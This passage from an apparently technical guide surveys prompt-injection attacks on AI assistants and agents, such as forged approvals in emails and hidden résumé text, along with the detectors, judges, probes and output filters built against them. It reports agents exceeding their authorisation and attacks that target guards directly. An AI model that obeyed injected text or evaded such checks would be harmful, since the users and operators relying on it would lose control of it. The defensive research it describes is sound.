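Their own experiment doesn't demonstrate the limit. Sonnet 4.6 accepted a forged user message that was inside an email from somebody else. The application had enough information to establish that the user had not typed it into the conversation, so the two situations were distinguishable in principle, and the model attributed the words to the wrong person. A rule that only messages typed by the user into the conversation can authorise sending would have stopped every attack of that kind. It would also have made the assistant ignore genuine approvals that the user had sent to colleagues, unless the assistant could check them.

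The agent can also ask the user, which counts as verification in the proof. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not, although more cautious agents may be more likely to ask. However, people are not reliable verifiers. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

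For some claims there is nothing to look up and nobody useful to ask. An applicant with three years of experience can write "five years" on the résumé in ordinary black type. The line contains no instruction and doesn't change the rubric. But unless the company checks with former employers, the assistant will give the applicant the same score as someone who really has five.

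## Detecting injected instructions

A *detector* is a program that looks for injected instructions. It could recognise the line of white text in the résumé, because the line is an instruction in a document that shouldn't contain any, but it would not catch a false "five years". It could then withhold the résumé or alert a recruiter before the hiring assistant gives a score. Detectors require no change to the model, so they are among the easiest defences to add.

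Most detectors check whether a text contains an injection. Others look for signs that the model is following one. Models ignore many injections, so the two kinds of detector often give different results. A company that uses a model to score applicants needs the first kind to learn which applicants tried to cheat, and the second to learn which scores to check again.

### Why most alarms can be false

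A detector's *recall* is the share of injections it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. The chance that an alarm is real depends on both rates and on how common injections are. Suppose an application reads 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 contain an injection, and its detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 990 injections and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless items, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Perfect recall would add only ten real alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real.

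False alarms also add up over a task. If each harmless item has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of at least one. An application that stops at every alarm would then fail nearly a fifth of its ordinary tasks.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a small language model that developers train on labelled examples of injected and harmless text. It reads one piece of text, usually without the user's request, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The application flags any text that scores above a threshold, commonly 0.5. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more injections. These classifiers detect only whether text contains an injection, since they have no information about what the application's model does with the text.

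*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers on text that agents receive. For harmless examples, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and kept the outputs. Liu then planted known attacks in the same environments and labelled every output that changed. A third test, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and code. The table shows six of the classifiers. Its last three columns, one per test, give the share of injections each classifier caught at a threshold that produced 1% false alarms on that test.

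| Classifier | False alarms on AgentDojo, default threshold | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
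| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests, though these figures slightly overstate every classifier's performance, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless text used to measure the classifier. A developer who chose by BIPIA alone would have picked PIGuard, which gave its highest possible score to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

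PIGuard's training data largely explains its results. The data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing attacks that were not in its training data, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs had trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources checked.

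On BIPIA, injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them and an older version of Prompt Guard caught 39%. Every other detector shown caught at most 20%. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacking agents the same sort of goal.

False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the text. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on short tool outputs, but in *LongPIBench* (2026), a test with long documents, it flagged 41% of harmless résumés while catching every injected one. The original Prompt Guard flagged no harmless résumés in that test but missed 42% of the injected ones. It did flag 69% of harmless passages retrieved to answer questions, according to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026). Many of those passages were documentation and how-to text, which is full of commands to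 the reader.

Single words can have a similar effect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a safety-screening model, wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three. High recall is therefore not enough by itself. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), one published classifier caught every attack but also flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts.

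### A second model as judge

A developer can ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains an injection, instead of training a classifier to detect injections. The model can also receive the user's request, which helps it identify text unrelated to the task. In *PromptArmor* (2025), the model also extracts any injected words, and the application removes them before passing the rest to the agent. The hiring assistant could then score the résumé without the white line.

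Liu gave two judge models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request along with each tool output. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers did. Larger judges are not reliable at that rate either. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples: a GPT-5.5 judge, two versions of Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a model built to output probabilities for automatic decisions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, GPT-5.5 caught 8.4% of attacks, Jev 12.5%, and the Prompt Guard models about 1% each. At the ordinary threshold, GPT-5.5 caught 82.9% of attacks but flagged 13.0% of harmless inputs. The mix of examples was unusually hard. Most of the attacks came from BIPIA, and most of the harmless inputs came from a collection that includes deliberately confusing prompts.

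Since a judge is slow, one common proposal is to run a fast classifier on every input and send only the uncertain cases to the judge. In the same experiment, the classifiers took about 0.04 seconds per input and the judge took 3.9 seconds. But to miss at most 1% of attacks, the combined system had to send the judge more than 91.8% of all inputs, and it still flagged over 40% of the harmless ones. This poor result is largely due to the judge's threshold, which Lan and colleagues had set to miss as few attacks as possible. On the examples they used to set it, the judge flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs.

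The best recent results come from small models trained specifically to detect injections. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters to protect agents that browse the web. Each model reads the user's instruction, the page's code and a screenshot. It outputs a verdict, its reasoning, the location of any injection and the attacker's apparent goal.

On test pages from sites outside its training data, the smaller model caught 99.6% of the injections, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. Its false-alarm rate was 0.26% over 7,605 steps of an agent's ordinary work on simulated websites. GPT-5.4, judging the same test pages, caught 92.1% of the injections, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. PromptArmor caught 53% and flagged about 45% of the harmless pages, which is close to guessing. Its performance depends on which model reads the pages, however.

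A guard has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can aim text at the guard as well as the agent. An earlier guard for web agents caught 85.2% of the injected test pages, but only 22.9% when the pages' code also contained text aimed at the guard. WARD, a newer guard whose training included attacks of this kind, caught all the pages with the added text.

Cao and colleagues also trained WARD against an attacker that revised its failed attacks. In an adaptive test built by other researchers, about 3% of attacks succeeded against WARD and 92% against each of PromptArmor and Prompt Guard. WARD's developers ran this comparison themselves, and many defences with similar figures have failed once outsiders attacked them, including the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested.

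### Known-answer tests

A *known-answer test* uses a model's weakness to prompt injection as a measuring instrument. The detector picks a random string, the secret key, and instructs a separate model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. It then appends the text under test. If the key is missing from the output, something in the text has probably diverted the model. The rule is to flag the text *x* when

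k ∉ g(s ∥ x)

where *k* is the key, *g* is the detection model, *s* is the instruction to repeat the key, and ∥ joins two texts.

An ordinary model may resist the injection and repeat the key, in which case the detector misses the attack. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections. They alternated between finding new injections and training the model on them. They looked for injections that would control the application's model but still let the detection model repeat the key, then trained the detection model to omit the key when given those injections and repeat it when given clean text. Across seven language tasks and nine existing attacks, the false-alarm rate was close to zero and the detector missed at most 7% of injections.

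Those tests included short texts such as phone messages, and the result has not held for long ones. In *LongPIBench*, DataSentinel flagged 99% of harmless résumés, and between 54% and 100% of harmless documents across four tasks. A model trained to be easily diverted may fail to repeat the key after reading any long document. In the adaptive comparison by Cao and colleagues, attacks got past DataSentinel in 46% of cases.

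A known-answer test shows whether text can divert the detection model, which may differ from the model the application uses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is also less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. For example, an applicant who wants a better score can supply misleading facts for the rubric. The detection model can read those facts and still repeat the key, in which case the test does not detect the manipulation.

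### Signals inside the model

A developer who runs an open-weight model can also examine its internal activity as it processes the text. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of doing this:

- **PIShield** reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, in one chosen layer, and applies a classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
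- **The Jacobian lens**, from Anthropic, translates activations into words the model is disposed to use, which can include words about an attack. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on its output.
- **Attention Tracker** measures how far certain parts of the attention mechanism have shifted from the trusted instruction to other text.
- **Role probes**, adapted from the work of Ye and colleagues, estimate how strongly the model represents outside text as a system message.
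- **An exposure probe** reads the model's state just before it responds, and estimates whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models and used other models to judge whether each response followed the injection. They then compared the successful attacks, and separately the failed ones, with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

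| Method | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probes | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. A blatant injection may be easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject, so it can produce a strong detection signal but do no harm. Attention Tracker was much better at detecting attacks that worked, presumably because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

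The choice of attacks may account for part of this pattern. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that had worked, and these made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. A method could score them highly because of the added wording. But the pattern was the same on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successes were strengthened versions. The exposure probe's result is harder to explain, since its developers trained it to detect whether an injection was present and it still did better on successful attacks.

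BASIS, another project that Gupta and Tembey describe, provides more direct evidence. Its detector of presence separated injected from clean inputs perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A detector trained on the outcomes reached 0.953. A model can also recognise an attack without resisting it. In a study of 634 cases where the exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47.0%.

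A detector's false-alarm rate depends on its threshold, so an AUROC alone doesn't give it. On the résumés in *LongPIBench*, PIShield raised no false alarms but missed 45% of injections, while Attention Tracker missed none but flagged 35% of harmless résumés. Gupta and Tembey's attacker never received the detectors' scores, so their results don't show how well these signals work against someone trying to suppress them.

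### Checking actions against the user's task

A detector can also examine what the agent is about to do instead of the incoming text. Task Shield gives a second model the user's request and the proposed tool call, and asks whether the call serves the request. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked. If the agent still proposes the same call, the call probably came from something it read. Both methods detect an injection after it has influenced the agent but before the resulting call can do harm.

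Wang and colleagues tested such checks on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, using tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads. MELON stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to a different tool. It did little against attacks that changed a detail of the correct tool call, the outcome of a condition or the result of a calculation. The WhatsApp attack, which used the right tool with the wrong recipient, is one of these harder cases. Task Shield tripled the time per task, and MELON nearly doubled it.

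The guard that Zheng and colleagues built rarely blocked authorised actions, but false alarms are likely whenever a user delegates a decision to a document. If a user asks an agent to follow a project's setup guide, for instance, the necessary commands are in the guide, not in the request. Wang and colleagues measured completed tasks instead of false alarms. By their count, 34 of 41 published defences can't handle such tasks without a person's help.

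### Skills and other modules made of instructions

A detector that looks for instructions will find them in every prompt module, because modules consist of instructions. If the hiring company ran one on its own rubric, the detector would correctly report instructions, but its alarm would be useless as a warning. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills pose the same problem, and *RouteGuard* (2026) describes it for both scanners that match known patterns and models that judge a text's intent.

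*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) found that Attention Tracker scored an AUROC of 0.564 on skills, barely better than guessing. The paper's own detector splits a skill into sections, uses a very small model to rank them by how much attention they draw, and sends the top five to a larger model, which judges whether any is malicious. In a laboratory test, this detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills and flagged none of the 120 harmless ones.

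They then scanned 134,934 skills from three public marketplaces for about $34, and the detector flagged 359. Two reviewers agreed that 131 of these were malicious and 27 were false alarms. Another 80 were tools for security testing, and the reviewers could not settle the remaining 121. The paper's precision of 83% leaves out both of those groups. The confirmed malicious skills were 36% of everything flagged. That is still far better than the 9% in the invented example, and it required the detector to flag only about one in every 376 skills. Nobody reviewed a random sample of the unflagged skills, so the number of malicious skills that the scan missed is unknown.

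Many of the false alarms were skills that discuss security, such as ones that warn users about malware. For tool descriptions, a detector can avoid this problem by comparing the description with the tool's code. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) has a model summarise what the code does and flag the tool if its description doesn't match. This requires access to the code, which the operator of an outside server may not provide.

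### Checking the output

The last place to check for injected instructions is the application's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The system prompt contained three secrets, including a login token, and an automated attacker tried to extract them through ordinary conversation. The attacker sent ten messages a round and revised them according to the replies.

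Rules in the prompt, markers around the user's text, a stated ranking of instructions and a filter on the input all eventually failed. The longest-lasting of these held for 277 rounds. Only the two configurations with an *output filter* had no leaks. This filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. It detects attacks that have already worked on the model, and no wording can get around the rule it applies. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would total 30,000.

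The filter was almost guaranteed a near-perfect record, because the experiment counted a leak only if a reply contained exact pieces of the system prompt, which is also what the filter blocks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would escape both the filter and the count. When they combined all the other defences without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but even the highest leak score was too low for a complete secret. They sent only attacks, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing for AI.

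The task was also unusually well suited to an output filter because the developer knew in advance exactly which strings to block. Such a filter can keep passwords out of a company assistant's replies, but it can't protect an applicant's score from manipulation, because a 4 that is wrong for one résumé is acceptable for another.

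## Finding interference by inspection and testing

A detector of injected instructions can't single out the sentence about warmth in the hiring assistant's tone module. An engineer can look for such sentences before they change applicants' scores by reading the modules for instructions that might conflict, or by running the application with and without a module and comparing the results. Reading takes little effort and can cover every pair of modules, but it only predicts interference. Running the application measures its behaviour, but the work grows quickly with the number of modules.

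### Reading a prompt for conflicts

Mason published *Arbiter*, a framework for inspecting system prompts, in March 2026 and corrected the paper in October. Its first method has three steps:

1. Divide the prompt into blocks and label each with its subject, the situations it covers and its force (whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs).
2. Select the pairs of blocks that could conflict, for example because they cover the same tool.
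3. Apply five rules to those pairs. The rules look for commands that contradict prohibitions, overlapping instructions, unclear priorities, unstated dependencies and repeated text.

Ordinary code can apply the simplest rules, and a language model applies the others. For the 56 blocks of Claude Code's prompt, Mason counts 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 possible checks, but this includes each pair twice and each block paired with itself. Without these duplicates and self-pairs, there are 7,700. The selection step left 100 to 200 pairs.

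The analysis found 21 patterns of interference: four contradictions, 13 overlaps, two unclear priorities and two unstated dependencies. The contradictions all concerned TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. One part of the prompt required the model to use it "always", but the instructions for committing code and proposing changes were to "never" use it. The overlaps were rules that appeared in two or three slightly different versions, such as the rule to read a file before editing it. These versions agree now but could conflict if somebody edits only one of them.

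In Mason's second method, which has no rules, a series of language models read each prompt and noted anything interesting. Each model received the earlier models' findings and an instruction to look elsewhere. This produced 152 findings for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and cost about $0.27.

One of them concerned saved preferences in Gemini CLI. When a conversation grows too long, the agent compresses it into a summary in a fixed format, which the prompt describes as the agent's only memory from then on. The format has no field for saved preferences, so Mason concludes that compression is guaranteed to delete them. The memory tool and the compression prompt each work as designed, but nobody specified how they should work together.

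Mason did not run Gemini CLI to test whether a saved preference disappears. The preference would survive if the model wrote it into another field of the summary or if the application reloaded it from a file. Mason also cites, as independent confirmation, a bug that Google fixed in the same compression step. This is weak evidence, because the bug was an endless loop and the fix did not touch saved preferences.

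The October corrections weaken the other findings too. The first version said that a person had reviewed all 152 findings, but Mason recorded no verdict on individual findings, so there is no figure for *precision*, the share of findings that are real. The first version also said that different models had confirmed the findings, but they could not have done so because they were instructed not to repeat one another's findings. Mason labelled the 21 patterns by hand, and nobody else labelled the same prompt independently.

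Mason had also linked single long prompts, like Claude Code's, to contradictions, and prompts assembled from modules, like Gemini CLI's, to gaps between the modules. The paper now treats this as a hypothesis because it covers only one prompt of each style. The findings describe the prompts as they were in February 2026, and Willison has since noted that Claude Code's system prompt shrank by 80%.

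### Missed conflicts and false alarms

*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a conflict detector's results with human labels on 300 pairs of instructions, 60 of which were incompatible. Like Arbiter, the detector first selects pairs and then has a language model classify them. A strict filter kept only pairs of the same type, such as two rules about tools, that applied in overlapping situations. A looser filter also kept pairs whose type or situation was doubtful, or whose meanings were close.

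| Selection of pairs | Conflicts found (of 60) | False alarms (of 240 compatible pairs) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| Strict filter plus doubtful pairs | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| No filter | 55 | 24 | 70% |

The strict filter lost 24 conflicts, mostly because the program had mislabelled an instruction's type or the situations it covered. Arbiter's selection step depends on similar labels, so it may lose conflicts in the same way. The detector's precision figures are also inflated because a fifth of these pairs conflicted. If only 1% of an application's pairs conflicted, about 18% of the looser filter's warnings would be correct.

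False alarms are also more common when a checker can't read everything that determines the application's behaviour. *λ_A* (2026) reports that a checker for agents' configuration files had a precision of 54% when it read only those files, and at least 96% when it also read the program's code. Other tools mostly find style problems. In *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), an off-the-shelf checker tested on 407 system prompts flagged overlong sentences in 95% of them and vague quantities in 87%. Its rule for exposed secrets flagged four prompts, none of which contained a credential.

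Language models are fairly good at finding contradictions when that is their only task. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added contradictory requirements to 100 writing instructions, such as asking for both exactly five sentences and at least ten. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When it had to carry out an instruction with one or two conflicts, it told the user about them in only 45% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. This experiment supports the claim that the same model can detect and resolve conflicts, but detects them much more reliably in a separate call. Mason makes the stronger claim that the agent that resolves a conflict can't be the one that detects it.

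A conflict in the text does not always change what the application does. Many readers would treat the ban on TodoWrite during a commit as an exception to the general rule, and a model may do the same. But in a controlled test on 164 programming tasks, Huang and colleagues found that incompatible instructions lowered the success rate from 82.3% to 71.6%, while redundant instructions lowered it only to 75.8%.

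Interference can also occur without any conflict in the text. The officer's sentence about warmth contradicts nothing in the rubric, so a search for contradictions would miss it. Reading the source files also can't reveal an instruction that drops out of the context during a long session. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this fault separately from conflicting instructions. Because inspection can miss such faults, it is most useful for choosing what to test first.

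### Paired runs

The basic test runs the same cases with and without a module, or before and after an edit, and keeps everything else fixed, including the model and its settings. But results vary even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. The success rate of a single set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero did not remove the variation. Each run is only one draw from the possible results (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*), so a developer who runs a test once before an edit and once after it could easily see a three-point drop that the edit did not cause.

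Repeating each case helps, but only up to a point. If a test has *n* cases and runs each one *r* times under each version, the variance of the average shift is

(σ_c² + 2σ_r² / r) / n

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of the scores between identical runs, and σ_c is the standard deviation of the edit's true effect across cases. Repeating runs shrinks only the σ_r term, while adding cases shrinks both terms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons, scores typically vary more between runs than between questions, so repeats are usually worthwhile. But they can't replace additional cases, because three runs for each of 12 job descriptions still give only 12 paired differences.

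The number of cases needed depends on Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from setting the *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. Lin and Liu reported a *d* of 0.63 in their job-scoring experiment. For that effect, the formula gives 7.84 / 0.397, or about 20 cases, and the small-sample correction raises this to about 22. With their 12 cases, a test would detect an effect of that size only about half the time. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 80 cases.

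Suppose the officer's edit raises the hiring assistant's scores by 0.2 points on average, with σ_c at 0.2 and σ_r at 0.3. With one run per version, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.47, so *d* is 0.43 and the engineer needs about 45 résumés. With three runs per version, *d* rises to 0.63 and 22 résumés are enough. The total number of runs rises from 90 to 132, so repeating runs makes most sense when realistic test cases are scarcer than computing time.

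Engineers should also compare individual cases, because large changes can cancel out in an average. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes a robot control experiment that replaced one module with independently trained versions of it. Some replacements raised the robot's success rate by up to 55 points and others lowered it by up to 59, but the average change was indistinguishable from zero.

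### Adding or removing one module at a time

A paired test of a whole collection of modules can show that something is wrong but not which module is responsible. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) recommends starting with no extensions and adding one at a time, with a measurement at each step. If results get worse when extension C is added to A and B, the developer tests C alone, C with A, and C with B.

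If C helps by itself but does harm when used with A, the two conflict, and the developer should reword one of them. If C does harm whenever the number of extensions passes some limit, the context is probably too full, and the developer should shorten or remove text. A useless extension should already have shown no benefit when tested alone.

Microsoft summarises the effect of the whole collection as *net lift*:

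net lift = (outcome with all extensions) − (outcome with none)

In Microsoft's example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements, extension A improves the outcome by 15%, extension B improves it by 12%, and the two together improve it by only 10%. Microsoft attributes the gap between 10% and the expected 27% to a "composition tax". The gap alone doesn't prove interference, because the total would fall short of 27% anyway if both extensions corrected some of the same mistakes. Better evidence is that A and B together do worse than A alone, so adding B must have done some harm. Microsoft also says it has measured extensions that helped on their own but did harm when combined with just one other, though it gives no figures.

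A remove-one test runs the full collection of modules, then runs it again with each module removed in turn, so 30 modules need 31 configurations. It measures each module's effect in the context where the application will use it. However, it can miss a fault that two modules each cause independently, because removing one leaves the other in place. If the tone module and the memory file both told the hiring assistant to dwell on applicants' strengths, removing only the tone module might change nothing.

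The tests must also include tasks the module was not meant to affect. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line that limited the length of Claude Code's messages had passed several weeks of internal tests before release, and only a broader set of tests exposed the harm. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases. Lin and Liu add that developers should repeat such tests whenever they change models, because results from one model may not hold for the next.

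### Covering many combinations with few configurations

Some modules cause harm only in particular combinations, so a thorough developer would test every pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among *n* modules, which is 435 for 30 modules and about 50 million for 10,000 skills. At 22 cases per pair and three runs per case, testing the 435 pairs would take 28,710 runs, not counting the comparison runs without the pair.

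Running so many tests also produces false alarms. At the 5% threshold, about 22 of 435 harmless pairs would by chance appear to interfere. Dividing the threshold by 435 prevents most of these false alarms but raises the number of cases needed per pair from 22 to roughly 60.

Software testers have a way to reduce the number of combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute, reports that most software failures depend on only one or two conditions, such as an altitude of zero together with a low volume. Testers can therefore find most faults without trying every combination of every setting, as long as they try every combination of any two. They do this with a *covering array*, a list of configurations in which every pair of modules appears in all four possible states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Four configurations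 are enough for three modules, although there are eight possible combinations:

| Configuration | Tone module | Memory file | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

The saving grows with the number of modules. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, give the largest number of modules that *m* configurations can cover, for *m* of at least four:

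C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the brackets around m/2 mean rounding down. Eight configurations can cover C(7, 3) = 35 modules, so they are enough to cover all 435 pairs of 30 modules. Running each of 22 cases three times per configuration takes 528 runs, compared with 28,710 if each pair had its own configuration.

The design is unusable for 10,000 skills. The same formula gives only 17 configurations, but the first switches on every skill, and each of the others switches on about 44% of them, or more than 4,000 at once. If an application can reasonably load 30 skills together, each configuration tests 435 pairs, and testing every pair at least once would take about 115,000 configurations. For large collections, Lin and Liu also suggest testing a random sample of pairs, or favouring pairs that are close in meaning. Favouring similar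 pairs fits the evidence that skills for the same job compete much more than unrelated ones.

A covering array works best for faults that appear nearly every time two conflicting modules are used together, such as a missing section in the output. It is much less suited to detecting small shifts in scores, because eight average scores can't separate the effects of 435 pairs, and opposite effects may cancel out within one configuration. When a configuration fails, the engineer still has to remove modules to find the pair responsible. NIST (2016) reports that no known software failure had involved more than six conditions, but this evidence comes from conventional programs and may not hold for prompts.

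### Tracing a failure to a skill

When an agent fails, the engineer needs to know whether a skill caused the failure or the agent would have failed anyway. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied this question with 574 tasks from two benchmarks. For each skill the benchmarks supplied, they looked for up to five similar ones on public sites. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted the tasks with different skills and with none, while the task, the data and the automatic checker stayed the same.

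One method compares a suspect run, called the *target run*, with a *reference run* of the same task that used a different skill or none. If the target run fails and the reference run passes, the target run's skill is a suspect. If both pass, the skill is suspected of wasting effort when the target run used more time and more tokens than the reference run, and more than twice as much of at least one of them.

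These comparisons produced 665 candidates. Dong and colleagues removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases where the checker seemed to be at fault, which left 125 failures and 182 cases of wasted effort. Only two of the failures came from applying a skill to an unsuitable task. In 82, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. For example, one skill's sample code let users adjust how a program searched documents but not which model it used. The agent followed the sample and omitted the model settings, which the task required. Of the cases of wasted effort, 67 involved excessive checking of finished work, the most common form.

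The skill may not have been responsible every time. Each pass or fail verdict came from a single run, and Dong and colleagues describe no repeats. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one agent solved 15.5% of tasks in all five runs and 52.9% in at least one, so results differed between identical runs on more than a third of the tasks. For a stronger agent, they differed on 27%. Comparing several skills on the same task makes a difference by chance even more likely. If every run had a 90% chance of passing regardless of the skill, 47% of tasks with six runs would still include at least one pass and one failure.

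Dong and colleagues relied mainly on reading to rule out such accidents. They examined the skill, the record of each run and the checker's output, excluded ambiguous cases, and agreed on a cause as a group. They also required time or tokens to at least double, which excludes small fluctuations in either. These precautions probably removed many accidental differences, but a person who reads a failed run beside a skill can often find a plausible link between them.

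Repeating both runs would give stronger evidence. If the agent passes two times out of ten with the skill and nine times out of ten without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 0.5% of comparisons. Some of the gap may come from having more text in the context, so an engineer who suspects the skill's particular instructions should also test a harmless skill of similar length.

Dong and colleagues also built SkillTriage, a tool in which GPT-5.5 compares the two runs and names the cause. Its answer exactly matched theirs for 88.8% of the failures and 72.5% of the cases of wasted effort. They gave the tool only cases in which people had already confirmed that a skill did harm, so it can help explain how the harm happened but has not been shown to determine whether a skill did harm.

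### Making drift visible in production

Tests before release can't include every request that users will make, so the application also needs records from which an engineer can reconstruct a change. Anthropic had three separate problems in the spring of 2026: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and the limit on message length. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, which the company at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. To separate such causes, a log needs to show which changes applied to each request. For the hiring assistant, each entry should include:

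- the version and order of every module in the context, and anything that the application cut or summarised
- the model's version and settings
- the skills that were available and the ones that the agent opened
- the score for each item in the rubric, as well as the final recommendation
- the tool calls, tokens and time used

The separate scores matter because the tone module could raise every applicant's score by a fraction of a point without changing any recommendation. For a skill, the equivalent is a record of whether each result met the skill's core functions. Yan and colleagues used such a record to find losses that task completion did not show. The log should also keep individual results with any averages.

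Even with good records, detecting drift from live traffic scores is slow because the applicants change as well as the prompt. The baseline scores in the job-scoring experiment had a standard deviation of 1.23, so a developer would need about 820 scores from each month to detect a shift of 0.17 between two months with different jobs. Scoring the same 22 jobs under both versions of the prompt would give the same power if the differences between paired scores varied as little as they did in that experiment.

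The hiring company could therefore keep a fixed set of résumés and rescore them at regular intervals and after every edit and model update. If those scores change, the application has changed. If only the scores of live applicants change, the applicants may have changed, or the fixed set may no longer resemble them. The engineer could check by scoring a sample of recent résumés with both the current and previous modules.

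## Isolating untrusted content

Developers can use tests and logs to find out whether a text has changed the hiring assistant's behaviour, but only after the model has read it. They can also design the application so that a résumé cannot trigger certain actions, whatever it contains. A planted instruction might still get past every detector, but it could not make the assistant email the company's files to a stranger.

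### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the strictest version of this aim, *noninterference*, in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Slides from Purdue University present this as a test. If the first group's commands are removed from any sequence and the rest are run, the second group should observe exactly what it would have observed with all the commands in place.

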